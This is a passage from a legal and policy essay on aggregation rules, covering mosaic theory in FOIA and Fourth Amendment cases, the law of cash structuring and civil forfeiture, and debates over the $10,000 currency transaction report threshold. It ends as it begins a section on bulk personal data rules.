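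The same reasoning could also apply to almost any record, because almost any record could be part of some mosaic. Judges do not always accept it. The Sixth Circuit, considering the same kind of immigration hearings, held that the First Amendment barred the government from closing all of them.

The government replies that judges cannot know what an adversary already knows. A single helicopter photograph can reveal the battalion's location to someone who has narrowed it to four bases, even though it would be worthless to someone with no other clues. The Fourth Circuit made this point in 1972, when it wrote that something trivial to the uninformed "may appear of great moment" to a person with a broader view. The judges in *Halkin*, *Sims* and the detainee case all quoted that passage.

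This is a good reason for judges to listen to officials, but a weaker reason to take their word. Officials don't know everything an adversary knows either; they have estimates, which they can show to a judge in private, as the NSA did in *Halkin*. When nobody knows what an adversary has, the burden of proof ought to matter. FOIA puts that burden on the agency, yet in the detainee case the uncertainty about what terrorists knew counted against the requesters.

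### The same name in Fourth Amendment law

Defendants and privacy advocates have used the government's mosaic argument against it. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. In *United States v. Maynard*, the government had used a GPS device to track a man's car for nearly a month. Anyone might have seen one of his trips, but a month of them gave a full picture of his life, so the D.C. Circuit judged the surveillance as a whole.

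The Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* and agreed that there had been a search, though the majority relied on the physical installation of the device. Justices Samuel Alito and Sonia Sotomayor supported some version of the mosaic approach in separate opinions. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a person's location records from a cell phone company.

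Just Security argues that the government should not use the mosaic argument to withhold records and then reject it when defending surveillance. If harmless records reveal more when a requester combines them, they also reveal more when an intelligence agency does. That seems factually right, but the two kinds of case give a judge different evidence. In *Jones* the police had already collected the month of movements, so a judge could see what they revealed together. In a FOIA case the judge usually has an official's prediction of what the combined records would reveal.

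Orin Kerr, a law professor, objects that courts applying the mosaic argument to the Fourth Amendment have no way to decide which acts to group together or for how long. Suppose police track a suspect's car for six days, stop for two weeks, and then obtain four days of his phone records, while officers from the next county film his front door for a week. A court could treat this as three short investigations or as one that lasted more than three weeks. An officer also needs to know before she starts whether she needs a warrant, but under a mosaic rule she may find out only after the information has been collected. Just Security replies that courts should not give up because drawing lines is difficult. But any line based on duration would give police a reason to stop just short of it and start again later.

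The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 29, 2026) largely avoids this problem for phone location data. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a "geofence" warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 meters of it. They obtained about two hours of location data on Okello Chatrie, who was charged with the robbery.

The government argued that *Carpenter* had involved a much longer period. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected that distinction, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The majority reasoned that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities, and it knew of no precedent for applying the Fourth Amendment only when police go "too far". In dissent, Alito cited the short duration as one reason to find no search. The article mentions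 neither mosaic theory nor any rule for adding separate periods together.

The majority didn't need such a rule. If obtaining two hours of phone location data is a search, a court has no reason to add up several short requests to decide whether together they amount to a search, and police gain nothing by splitting a month of data into two-hour requests. The drawback is that many short requests will now need a warrant too. Kerr's objection still applies to any surveillance in which a single observation is not a search.

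### How to test a mosaic claim

A mosaic claim can be tested once an agency names the conclusion it expects an adversary to reach. The CIA did this in *Sims* when it warned that a reader could use an institution's name to identify a researcher. Someone could have given the released grant proposals to two groups of historians with security clearances, told only one group the names of the 21 institutions, and asked both to identify the researchers. The CIA could then have checked their answers.

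If the historians without the institutions' names identified two researchers and those with the names identified twenty, that would be good evidence for withholding the names. If both groups identified twenty, the researchers could already be identified without the names, and if both identified two, the names didn't help. The testers could also reveal one institution at a time to find out which names helped identify researchers, and the CIA could release the rest.

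Past disclosures also provide evidence about whether disclosure harms national security. In *Halkin*, the plaintiffs pointed out that the government had admitted in a different lawsuit to acquiring six of one man's messages, and argued that national security had not suffered. The D.C. Circuit treated that disclosure as irrelevant because the government was free to make different choices in different cases. Although that was true, the earlier admission was also the closest thing available to a test of whether such disclosures cause harm. A foreign government would not have announced that it had changed its communication routes in response, but the NSA might have noticed messages disappearing and could have told the judges in secret.

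The detainee list would be harder to test, because terrorists know things about their own members that outsiders don't. Analysts could work with an invented membership list, but even if they failed to map the investigation, a real organization might still succeed. An agency could reasonably ask for a margin of safety, but it would still have to say in advance which result would lead it to release the names. Otherwise it could explain away any result it disliked.

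Courts already ask for some of this detail. In a 2020 ruling summarized in the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2020), a judge let the FBI withhold records under Exemption 7(A) after the FBI had reviewed every document for a mosaic effect and described the pending investigations that disclosure might harm. The description tied the claim to particular investigations, but the judge still had only the FBI's word that anyone could make the inference. The ruling covered a sample of the documents, and an agency could likewise test a sample instead of every page.

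## Splitting cash deposits and the Ratzlaf case

Cash is much easier to add up than information, yet until 1986 American courts disagreed about whether a bank customer broke the law by splitting cash into smaller transactions. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were increasingly moving money through banks. The Act lets the Treasury require reports on cash transactions. A bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) on any cash transaction above $10,000. The report identifies the customer, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can read it. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) explains, Congress allowed the Treasury to make customers report too, but the Treasury required reports only from banks. A customer who kept every transaction below $10,000 therefore hadn't failed to file a required report.

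### Prosecutions before 1986

People who hurried from bank to bank with amounts below the threshold became known as "smurfs", after the cartoon characters, according to *United States v. Morales-Vasquez*. No law mentioned this practice, so prosecutors relied on two general laws. The first punishes anyone who uses a "trick, scheme, or device" to conceal an important fact from a federal agency. The second punishes anyone who deliberately causes an act that would be a crime if he or someone else performed it directly.

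Oscar Tobon-Builes spent about $185,200 in cash on some twenty-one cashier's checks, which a bank draws on its own funds. Each cost less than $10,000, and he used several names, some of them false. A jury convicted him of concealment, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction in an opinion by Judge Gibson (1983). Tobon-Builes argued that he could not have concealed his transactions because he had no duty to report them. The judges thought it was enough that he knew the banks had a duty to report and deliberately stopped them from doing so.

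The First Circuit (1985) took the opposite view in the case of a bank customer named Anzalone, holding that he had committed no crime because the duty to report belonged to the bank. In November 1980 he had bought three checks from one bank on a single day for more than $25,000 in total. Over the next few weeks he bought nine more for $75,000. None of the twelve was above $10,000. The Ninth Circuit agreed the following year, in a case about customers who had moved cash to the Cayman Islands. Judge Beezer wrote that they did not have to tell their banks the nature of the transactions.

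The Fourth Circuit found a crime by combining a bank's duty with a customer's intent. The customer had split deposits totaling more than $10,000 a day among different tellers and branches, intending that the bank would fail to report the total. The bank had a duty to report it and innocently failed to do so.

Their theory works only if some bank has a duty to report, so people who kept returning to the same bank were at greater legal risk than those who spread their transactions across many. In *U.S. v. Denemark* (1986), a man had turned about $154,000 into checks, mostly at some fourteen institutions. Because the money was spread so thinly, the institutions owed no reports, and the Eleventh Circuit rejected the charge, although it had upheld Tobon-Builes's conviction three years earlier.

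### The offense Congress created

Congress banned structuring in October 1986, and the ban took effect the following January. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* prohibits three things when done "for the purpose of evading" a reporting duty. A person may not cause a bank to fail to file a report it owes, or cause it to file one with an important omission or falsehood. She also may not structure a transaction, help someone else do so, or try to do either. The ban on structuring applies even if no bank owes a report, so it covers a customer who splits a transaction among fourteen banks.

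A Senate committee gave the example of someone with $18,000 in cash who buys two $9,000 cashier's checks at different banks. That person can be liable, but only if the purpose was to keep the banks from filing reports. The committee also said someone who splits $2,000 into four $500 transactions is not liable, because a single $2,000 transaction would not have needed a report either.

The new section contained no criminal penalty, so prosecutors had to use an older section of the same law, which punished anyone "willfully violating" any of its rules. The Supreme Court justices in *Ratzlaf* disagreed only over what the word "willfully" added to the offense.

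### Ratzlaf's gambling debt

Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack one evening in October 1988 at the High Sierra, a Nevada casino. The casino gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash and said he did not want a report written. An official told him that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check for the whole debt without reporting it. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to take him around the local banks.

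The banks told Ratzlaf that they had to report large cash transactions too. He bought $9,500 cashier's checks, each from a different bank. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one each, but cancelled when they learned that the bank would file a report. He paid off $76,000 of the debt with eight of these checks. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more.

Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf, his wife and the casino employee, but never claimed that the cash came from a crime. Ratzlaf admitted that he had known about the banks' reporting duty and had split his purchases to avoid it, but argued that he had not known splitting was illegal. The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove he knew this. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him and sent him to prison. The Ninth Circuit affirmed, in line with nine other federal appeals courts. Only the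 First Circuit had ruled differently.

In January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held that the government had to prove that he knew structuring was unlawful. She reasoned that nobody can structure a transaction without intending to evade the reporting duty, so "willfully" would add nothing if it meant only that the defendant had this intent. She said judges should hesitate to treat any word in a statute as empty, especially one that defines a crime. Appeals courts had also read "willfully" as requiring a purpose to disobey the law when they applied it to the statute's other reporting rules. Ginsburg thought the word should have the same meaning for structuring, since it appeared in a single sentence that covered all of these rules.

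The government replied that anyone who structures deposits obviously has bad intentions, so the purpose of evading the report is bad enough by itself. Ginsburg disagreed. She described a small business owner who knows that the IRS can read the reports, and who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of making one larger deposit, to make an audit less likely. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. She also cited a federal stamp tax of 1862, which charged two cents on checks of $20 or more. The Court ruled in 1873 that a man who owed $20 could legally avoid the tax by writing two $10 checks. In 1994 people could still give a relative $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day without reporting a taxable gift.

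These examples show only that an ordinary person could easily think structuring was lawful, and Ginsburg did not claim they showed that it was. In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks warn their customers that structuring was banned, but it withdrew the proposal the next year. Ratzlaf's lawyer complained about this at the hearing, recorded in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1993), and a justice asked him how much good a poster would do if the bank hung it beside the pictures of wanted criminals.

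Justice Harry Blackmun's dissent started from the usual rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He answered the argument that his reading left "willfully" with no meaning by pointing out that the word applied to several reporting rules. Some of those rules did not specify any state of mind, so the word served a purpose there even if it added nothing to the ban on structuring. Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority, although at the hearing he had made the same point to Ratzlaf's lawyer and had found it hard to imagine an honest reason for avoiding a report that the bank would fill in anyway.

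Blackmun's reply about the earlier cases was stronger. Those cases concerned people who broke a reporting duty of their own. A traveler who knows she must report the $12,000 in her suitcase also knows that it is illegal not to report it, but a bank customer can know that the bank must file a report without knowing that the law forbids her to avoid one. The earlier courts never had to choose between knowledge of the reporting duty and knowledge of illegality, so their decisions could not settle which was needed to convict Ratzlaf.

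Blackmun also rejected the comparison with tax planning. He argued that Congress writes yearly limits and categories into tax law and expects people to arrange their affairs around them, whereas structuring deprives the government of all the information the reporting rule exists to collect. He predicted that prosecution would become "difficult or impossible in most cases". Ginsburg disagreed, because jurors who could infer that a defendant knew about the bank's duty to report could also infer that he knew about his own duty not to structure.

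### The amendment, and the offense today

There was little time for either prediction to come true. According to *Structuring*, a page from the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases in the following months because agents in finished investigations had generally not looked for evidence that the defendants knew structuring was illegal. Courts also applied the ruling to old cases, and people with earlier convictions filed large numbers of petitions. Much of this disruption came from changing the rules for existing cases, so it does not show how hard it would have been to collect the evidence in new investigations.

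An amendment that took effect on September 23, 1994, about eight months after the decision, gave the ban on structuring its own penalty and left out the word "willfully". The business owner who deposits $9,500 twice a week to avoid an audit now commits a crime even if she has never heard of the ban.

To convict someone of structuring today, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant arranged, or tried to arrange, cash transactions so that a bank would not file a CTR. The defendant must have known about the reporting duty, because nobody can set out to avoid a duty they don't know about. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, that the money came from a crime, or that any bank had to file a report.

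The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine. It rises to ten years and a doubled fine if the defendant was also breaking another federal law, or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The government can also take the money, and its use of this power later became controversial.

### What the bank must add together

The aggregation rule does not depend on the ban. It requires a bank to add up the cash transactions that it knows the same person made in one business day. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the bank includes its branches and any office where it only keeps records.

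It can be hard to tell who "the same person" is when the customer owns several companies. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells banks to presume that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner. The presumption no longer holds if, for example, the companies share an address and staff or repeatedly pay each other's bills. If the bank concludes that the companies are not independent, it adds their deposits together from then on. The bank can judge this from how the companies operate, without asking why the owner set up more than one.

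Suppose that a customer makes two cash deposits at one bank, and the bank knows that both are hers.

| Deposits | Her reason for making two | Does the bank owe a CTR? | Has she committed an offense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 and $5,000 on Monday | A client paid her after she had left the bank | Yes | No |
| $6,000 and $5,000 on Monday | She hoped to avoid a report | Yes | Yes |
| $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday | She hoped to avoid a report | No | Yes |
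| $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday | She banks each day's takings | No | No |

The dates and amounts determine whether the bank must file a report, but she commits an offense if she splits deposits in order to avoid one, even if the attempt fails. Splitting the $11,000 doesn't prevent a report, because the bank will add the deposits together. Splitting the $19,000 over two days does prevent one, so the government has to learn about the deposits in some other way.

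She commits an offense if she splits her deposits in order to prevent the bank's report, whatever her motive for preventing it. If she deposits her takings daily because she is afraid of burglars breaking into the shop, she has committed no offense. If she splits the money because she is afraid that burglars will hear about the report, she has committed one, because her purpose was to prevent the report.

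Prosecutors sometimes confuse the two ways of breaking the law, as they did in *United States v. Zayas* (Geraghty, 2025), an Eleventh Circuit case. An 87-year-old woman had wired $25,000 to Matthew Zayas's account after a caller pretended to be her grandson. Zayas withdrew $8,000 on December 19, 2018, and $8,100 and $8,500 the next day, at three Wells Fargo branches. Prosecutors charged him with causing the bank to fail to file a required report, which is a crime only if the bank had to file one. But at trial they talked mostly about structuring, which doesn't require proof that a report was due, and they proposed the wrong jury instructions.

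The conviction stood because the two withdrawals on the second day, December 20, came to $16,600, and the prosecutors had shown that the bank knew about both. Zayas had presented his driver's license or debit card to the tellers, and the bank's computers flagged an account if its cash transactions passed $10,000 in a day, even at different branches. If he had waited a day between withdrawals, the bank would not have had to file a report, and the prosecutors could have convicted him only of structuring.

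### How prosecutors prove purpose

Defendants rarely explain their purpose as openly as Ratzlaf did, so jurors usually have to infer it from the pattern of transactions. In an earlier case, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had split two land payments of about $270,000 each. The judges said they would be amazed if anyone ever wrote on a deposit slip that the deposit was meant to evade the reporting requirement.

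In *Zayas*, no deposit or withdrawal before the wire had exceeded $1,500. Within hours of its arrival, Zayas began to empty the account in three withdrawals, each just below the threshold and each at a different branch. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for going to three branches when a single branch could have paid out the whole sum. Geraghty held that the jury could infer from this both that Zayas knew about the reporting duty and that he meant to avoid it.

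The evidence against Robert Sperrazza, an anesthesiologist in Georgia, looks more like the bunching that economists find below other thresholds. He had his billing company mail him his patients' checks, and about every ten days he cashed between twenty and fifty of them. Judge Douglas Ginsburg's opinion in *United States v. Sperrazza* (2015) gives the figures for 2008. Sperrazza cashed checks on 36 days that year, and on 24 of them the total was between $9,000 and $10,000. He also deposited cash on 18 days, and on 14 of them the amount was in the same range. Neither kind of transaction ever exceeded $10,000.

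If Sperrazza had ignored the threshold, his totals should have fallen on both sides of it. At least one weekly bundle of checks did come to more than $10,000, but he never cashed that much at once. Similar figures would be weaker evidence against a shopkeeper who takes in about $9,500 every day, because her deposits would fall in the same range even if she weren't trying to avoid the threshold. A prosecutor would need to compare her deposits with her sales, or find out whether she had changed her habits after learning about the rule.

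A person's own statements can settle whether he was trying to avoid reports. Sperrazza had told one of his partners that he never cashed more than $10,000 at a time because he wanted to avoid reports and the attention of the IRS. He also had a motive, because he had not declared the income. Ratzlaf's canceled purchases were much the same kind of evidence, since a buyer who asks for two checks and no longer wants either after hearing about the report has shown that he is trying to avoid it.

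A defendant cannot disprove an intent to avoid reporting simply by pointing to a few large transactions, since people may learn about the rule late or care about it only for some of their money. In another case, the Eleventh Circuit upheld convictions for fifteen transactions just below $10,000, although the defendants had made others above that amount.

### Why one small deposit is not a crime

Every transaction in a structured series is lawful on its own, so prosecutors have to decide what to charge. They got this wrong in Jerry Lang's case. They believed he had received twenty-one payments of more than $10,000 each over eight months in 2008, had them broken into smaller checks, and cashed the checks separately. They charged him with 85 counts, each for structuring a single check, and a jury convicted him on 70.

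In *United States v. Lang*, Carnes (2013) threw out the whole indictment because the prosecutors had charged each check as a separate count. Structuring requires a purpose of evading the reporting duty, and a single check below $10,000 is not subject to that duty, so no count described a crime. The prosecutors asked the court to read the counts together, but each count of an indictment has to stand by itself.

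Carnes held that splitting a sum above $10,000 is one offense, no matter how many pieces the defendant splits it into. Two other appeals courts had already reached this result. In one case, a man broke $81,500 into ten deposits, and prosecutors charged each deposit as a separate crime. In the other, a man paid $24,000 to his mortgage lender in three installments on different days. The courts held that each man had committed one act of structuring. Otherwise the number of crimes would depend on the number of pieces, and a man who split $18,000 into eighteen deposits would have committed nine times as many crimes as a man who split it into two.

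Prosecutors charged Sperrazza with two counts of structuring, one for 2007 and one for 2008, each covering a long series of transactions. He objected that they had never accused him of having more than $10,000 in hand and then dividing it, since the checks had come in week by week. The court said they did not have to. A man who has $9,000 in checks and knows that more than $1,000 will arrive tomorrow can be guilty of structuring if he cashes the $9,000 today to avoid cashing everything together. The transactions in a count must still total more than $10,000, and the defendant must have made them in order to avoid a report.

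The government also admitted that it should not have divided the series by year. Banks total a customer's cash transactions separately for each business day, but the ban on splitting has no such time limit. Two years of transactions with one continuing purpose therefore make up one offense.

Judge Robin Rosenbaum agreed that Sperrazza was guilty but thought the majority had gone too far. In her view, people can only split a sum that already exists and that they control, as in the Senate committee's example of the $18,000. She asked about someone who earns $9,000 a week in cash and deposits it every week, partly to avoid a report. The government had suggested at the hearing that this was a crime. Rosenbaum warned that people with small incomes could face charges simply for going to the bank often.

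The majority answered that ordinary depositors are safe because they have no purpose of evading a report. That does not help the worker in Rosenbaum's example, who does have that purpose. Blackmun's dissent in *Ratzlaf* had suggested a better answer, which was to distinguish genuinely separate transactions from artificially divided ones. If the worker would have deposited her wages every week without a reporting rule, she has not divided anything, and it makes no difference that she is glad to avoid a report. If she would otherwise have saved up for a month and made one deposit, she has changed her behavior to avoid the report. This distinction would also cover the man who cashes his checks early, and no one would have to show that he controlled the whole sum. The majority did not adopt it, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016, according to Feldman's summary for law students,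 *United States v. Sperrazza*.

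## How the structuring ban was enforced, and at what cost

A prosecutor who charges a customer with structuring must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she meant to avoid a report. The government can take her money more easily through civil forfeiture, in which it sues the property instead of the owner and can win without charging anyone with a crime. Agents first need a warrant to seize the money, which a judge can grant on probable cause to believe that someone structured it. To keep the money, the government must show that structuring was more likely than not, but it doesn't have to show that the money came from a crime.

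In one such lawsuit, in Michigan, the government sued $59,675.03 that it had taken from an account at Fifth Third Bank. The owner won, but only because the government had missed a 90-day deadline for filing its complaint. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, later examined a sample of similar seizures and found no sign in 252 of them that the money came from a crime. Among those 252 cases, only the Michigan owner's had reached a judge's decision.

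### What the auditors found

In fiscal years 2012 to 2015 the IRS's criminal investigators seized $130.6 million in civil structuring cases, according to TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The auditors drew a random sample of 306 of the 431 investigations from the first three of those years. They excluded five that did not fit and 23 in which they could not trace the source of the money. Of the 278 left, 252 (91%) apparently involved lawful money, mostly from cash-heavy businesses such as restaurants, shops and gas stations. The other 26 involved an illegal source or other illegal activity. The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of the 252 lawful-money cases, and owners forfeited $17.1 million in the remaining 231.

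The 91% may be too high, because investigators often did not look very hard. Some federal prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures, in which agents spotted a pattern of deposits, seized the money, negotiated a settlement and moved on. The agents also rarely referred owners to the IRS's tax examiners, so some owners may have been hiding income that nobody found. The government kept their money anyway, although the IRS's own manual describes forfeiture as a tool for disrupting criminal enterprises.

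Agents relied mainly on bank records. TIGTA read the warrant applications, or similar documents, from 235 investigations. It found that 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 every evening would match both descriptions. 40% of the documents also included evidence from bank employees, such as a teller who remembered a customer taking back some cash to stay below $10,000. Like Ratzlaf's canceled purchases, that is much better evidence of purpose than the pattern of deposits. Only six of the 235 documents used statements an owner had made to investigators before the seizure.

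Agents usually took the money before asking owners to explain themselves. The IRS reasonably said that an owner who was warned might move the money, but this practice meant that judges signed warrants without hearing the owner's side.

The interviews gave the IRS some support. In 141 of the 229 interviews that TIGTA reviewed, the owner knew that cash above $10,000 required some kind of form and admitted deliberately staying below that amount. But such admissions do not always amount to structuring. Some owners said that their insurance policies restricted how much cash they could handle. An owner with a $10,000 insurance limit could truthfully admit both things without intending to evade a report, because she would stay below the limit even if banks reported nothing.

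TIGTA counted 54 owners with reasonable explanations of this kind, and found that agents had considered or checked only 11 of those explanations. It was more lenient towards another 30 owners, some of whom had wanted to avoid the "hassle" of filling out forms, which is hard to distinguish from wanting to avoid the report. Another 39 owners said they had wanted to keep their transactions from the government.

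Agents told owners about their rights, such as the right to remain silent, in only five of the 229 interviews. The IRS replied that its rules required this warning in tax investigations, and that these were banking investigations. In 110 interviews, agents waited until the end to tell the owner that they had already seized her money, and in 60 they did not tell her at all. In 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute if the owner settled the forfeiture case. An owner with a good defense might still accept such an offer, because structuring carries up to five years in prison.

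State and local police also had a financial interest in these cases, because those who helped with an investigation could ask for up to 80% of the proceeds. Of the $57.5 million that owners had forfeited by September 2015, $24.6 million went to state and local agencies. This gave the agencies a reason to prefer seizing a full bank account to pursuing a difficult investigation, though it doesn't prove that money influenced which cases they chose.

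### The 2014 policy and the 2019 law

In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional and a senior official approved. Later that month *The New York Times* reported that many owners had given up trying to recover their money. The Department of Justice announced a similar policy in March 2015. IRS investigations with civil structuring seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal 2012 to 171 in fiscal 2014, and they dropped to 22 in fiscal 2015. Agents still mishandled some cases after the change, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017).

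The IRS did not concede that it had broken the law. Its head of criminal investigation, Richard Weber, replied that the structuring law does not distinguish between legal and illegal money, as quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. He was right, and a change of policy could not fix the law. In June 2016 the IRS began writing to owners, telling them they could ask for their money back. It sent about 1,861 letters and had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit. TIGTA thought the IRS should simply return the money in the 231 cases, because some owners would be reluctant to deal with the government again.

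A later IRS chief could have reversed the new policy. In April 2017 members of both parties reintroduced the RESPECT Act, a bill to limit forfeitures when there was no underlying crime, as Money Laundering News (2017) reported. Congress adopted this kind of limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which allows the IRS to seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime. The IRS must also try to notify the owners within 30 days, and they can then ask for a prompt court hearing.

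The 2019 limits apply to seizures by the IRS but not by other agencies. They also did not change the offense itself, so a restaurant owner who splits deposits of legally earned cash to avoid a report can still go to prison.

### What happens to 21.5 million reports

The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Inflation has brought more businesses within reach of the structuring ban. A $9,500 deposit in 1972 was worth about $69,000 in 2023 prices, more than most restaurants would take to the bank at once. Today many ordinary businesses handle sums close to the threshold, so they could split deposits to avoid a report, and their innocent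 deposits can look like structuring.

Banks and other businesses filed about 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) in 2025, according to a June 2026 letter to FinCEN from two senior members of the House Financial Services Committee. The letter also says that law enforcement agencies accessed only 5.4% of CTRs. That figure comes from GAO, which checked more than 167 million CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 against FinCEN's records of which ones agencies had opened or downloaded through its online portal in the same period.

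The letter does not mention the limits of this method. Several agencies, including the FBI, download the reports into their own systems, and the 5.4% does not include searches there. Investigators can also read part of a report on the portal's results page without opening it. But agencies can download up to 5,000 reports at once, and each counts as accessed even if nobody reads it. Reports from 2023 had little time to become useful, but agencies had accessed only 7.6% of even the 2014 reports by 2023. After adding data from agencies' internal systems, GAO found that agencies accessed less than 3% of the decade's reports in fiscal 2023. The exact share is uncertain, but most reports clearly go unused.

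Critics say the threshold is too low. The Streamline Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). The new threshold would still be less than half the 1972 threshold in real terms. A House bill, H.R. 1799, would also raise and index the threshold. According to the June letter, low thresholds make banks spend money on paperwork instead of looking for serious crime. The letter's cost estimate of $59 billion a year covers financial-crime compliance in general, so it doesn't show how much a higher CTR threshold would save.

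Police and prosecutors search currency transaction reports (CTRs) as a database, and nobody knows in advance whose name they will look up, which weakens the argument based on unused reports. In GAO's survey of agencies with direct access, an estimated 91% considered CTRs important to their investigations or prosecutions. Officials also said the rule pushes criminals into structuring, which banks notice and report separately as suspicious activity. The rule can therefore help the police even when a criminal avoids a CTR. But an estimated 64% of agencies said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead.

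In nearly half of the IRS investigations opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a CTR for less than $20,000, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. A $30,000 threshold would eliminate those reports. But the share of investigations with a small report doesn't show that investigators needed it. Most CTRs are small, so small ones would turn up often even if they weren't useful. GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have removed at least 90% of CTRs. A better test would compare how often small and large reports led to information that investigators could not have learned elsewhere.

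The aggregation rule also adds to the burden, though the dispute is usually about the size of the threshold. A teller who accepts $4,000 in the morning cannot know whether the same person will return with $7,000. GAO found that some banks therefore record who is making every transaction and some record who is making any deposit of $500 or more, while others do so only above $10,000. One large bank had encountered reports with more than 750 parties. Investigators complained that such reports can combine unrelated transactions and make the money harder to follow. Someone has to watch transactions below the threshold to add them up, so an aggregation rule spares small actors less than its threshold suggests.

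### A lower threshold at the border

While lawmakers were debating a higher threshold, FinCEN lowered it for some money services businesses near Mexico, which cash checks, exchange currency and send money abroad. An order in March 2025 required those in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions of $200 or more, according to RegReport's *FinCEN order ramps up CTR filing by money services businesses* (2025). Six months later, FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses but extended the order to entire counties, as *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold* reports.

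The current order covers parts of Texas and New Mexico from September 3, 2026, to March 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). FinCEN cites the risk that drug cartels launder cash through these businesses. It also encourages the businesses to report customers who seem to be splitting transactions to stay below the new, lower threshold of $1,000.

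A lower threshold at the border is compatible with a higher one for banks. In fiscal 2023, agencies accessed 9.8% of the CTRs that money services businesses had filed since 2019, but only 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions. But most of these reports covered sums above $10,000, so the access rates don't show that a report on $1,000 is worth having.

The Treasury was also considering a higher general threshold in 2026. FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July that senior officials were discussing it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September, Bessent said he wanted to combine possible increases with credit for banks that have known their customers for a long time, PYMNTS reported. He gave no figure, and the threshold remained $10,000.

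In late November, Congress was due to adjourn within weeks, and members would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill in January, according to The Block's *House Committee advances Strategic Bitcoin Reserve bill with narrow path to passage* (2026). Democrats will then take control of both chambers, but this may matter less for the cash threshold because members of both parties have asked to raise it.

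### Penalties that track harm, and thresholds that expire

It is reasonable to judge whether someone broke the rule by her purpose, but purpose is a poor basis for deciding how much she should lose. Someone who splits $50,000 of restaurant takings to avoid paperwork has the same immediate purpose as someone who splits $50,000 of drug money, and before 2014 both could lose all of it. If penalties also depended on harm, depriving the government of a report might bring a modest fine, with forfeiture reserved for money that came from another crime or helped to hide one.

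Successful structuring hides the other crime, so the government may be unable to prove it. That is a good reason to keep an offense that doesn't require such proof and to let investigators treat a suspicious pattern as a lead, but it only weakly supports letting them seize all the money in an account because of the pattern alone.

Thresholds also need scheduled revision, and ordering officials to review them may not be enough. Congress told the Treasury to report on the CTR threshold by January 2022, but the report was still overdue in September 2026 and the threshold had not changed. A border order lapses after at most 180 days unless FinCEN renews it, so officials have to reconsider it about twice a year, and they have changed both the amount and the area. Automatic adjustment for inflation, as in the Streamline Act, would also update the threshold even if officials delayed, but it would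 correct only for rising prices. Someone would still have to check whether the reports were useful.

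## Bulk personal data and AI chips, where the threshold itself resists splitting

The ban on structuring has to rely on the customer's purpose because banks add up cash for only one business day, so a customer can stay below the threshold by depositing the rest the next day. Two newer American rules rely much less on purpose. One adds up sales of personal data over a year. The other limits exports of AI chips using a measure that stays the same when a manufacturer divides a chip into smaller ones.

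### Adding up a year of data sales

The Justice Department published the first rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, in the Federal Register in January 2025, and it took effect that April. It covers six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The department says these countries can buy data about Americans and use it to analyze their lifestyles, spending habits and financial problems.

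An American company may not knowingly sell bulk sensitive data to one of these governments or to a "covered person". Covered persons include companies based in those countries and most people who live there. The company may give a covered person access to bulk data through a job, an investment or a service contract only if it meets federal security requirements. Giving such access to bulk genetic and similar biological data is illegal even if the company meets those requirements.

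The meaning of "bulk" depends on the type of data. eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) gives these thresholds, which were still in force in August 2026:

| Type of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genetic sequences | 100 people |
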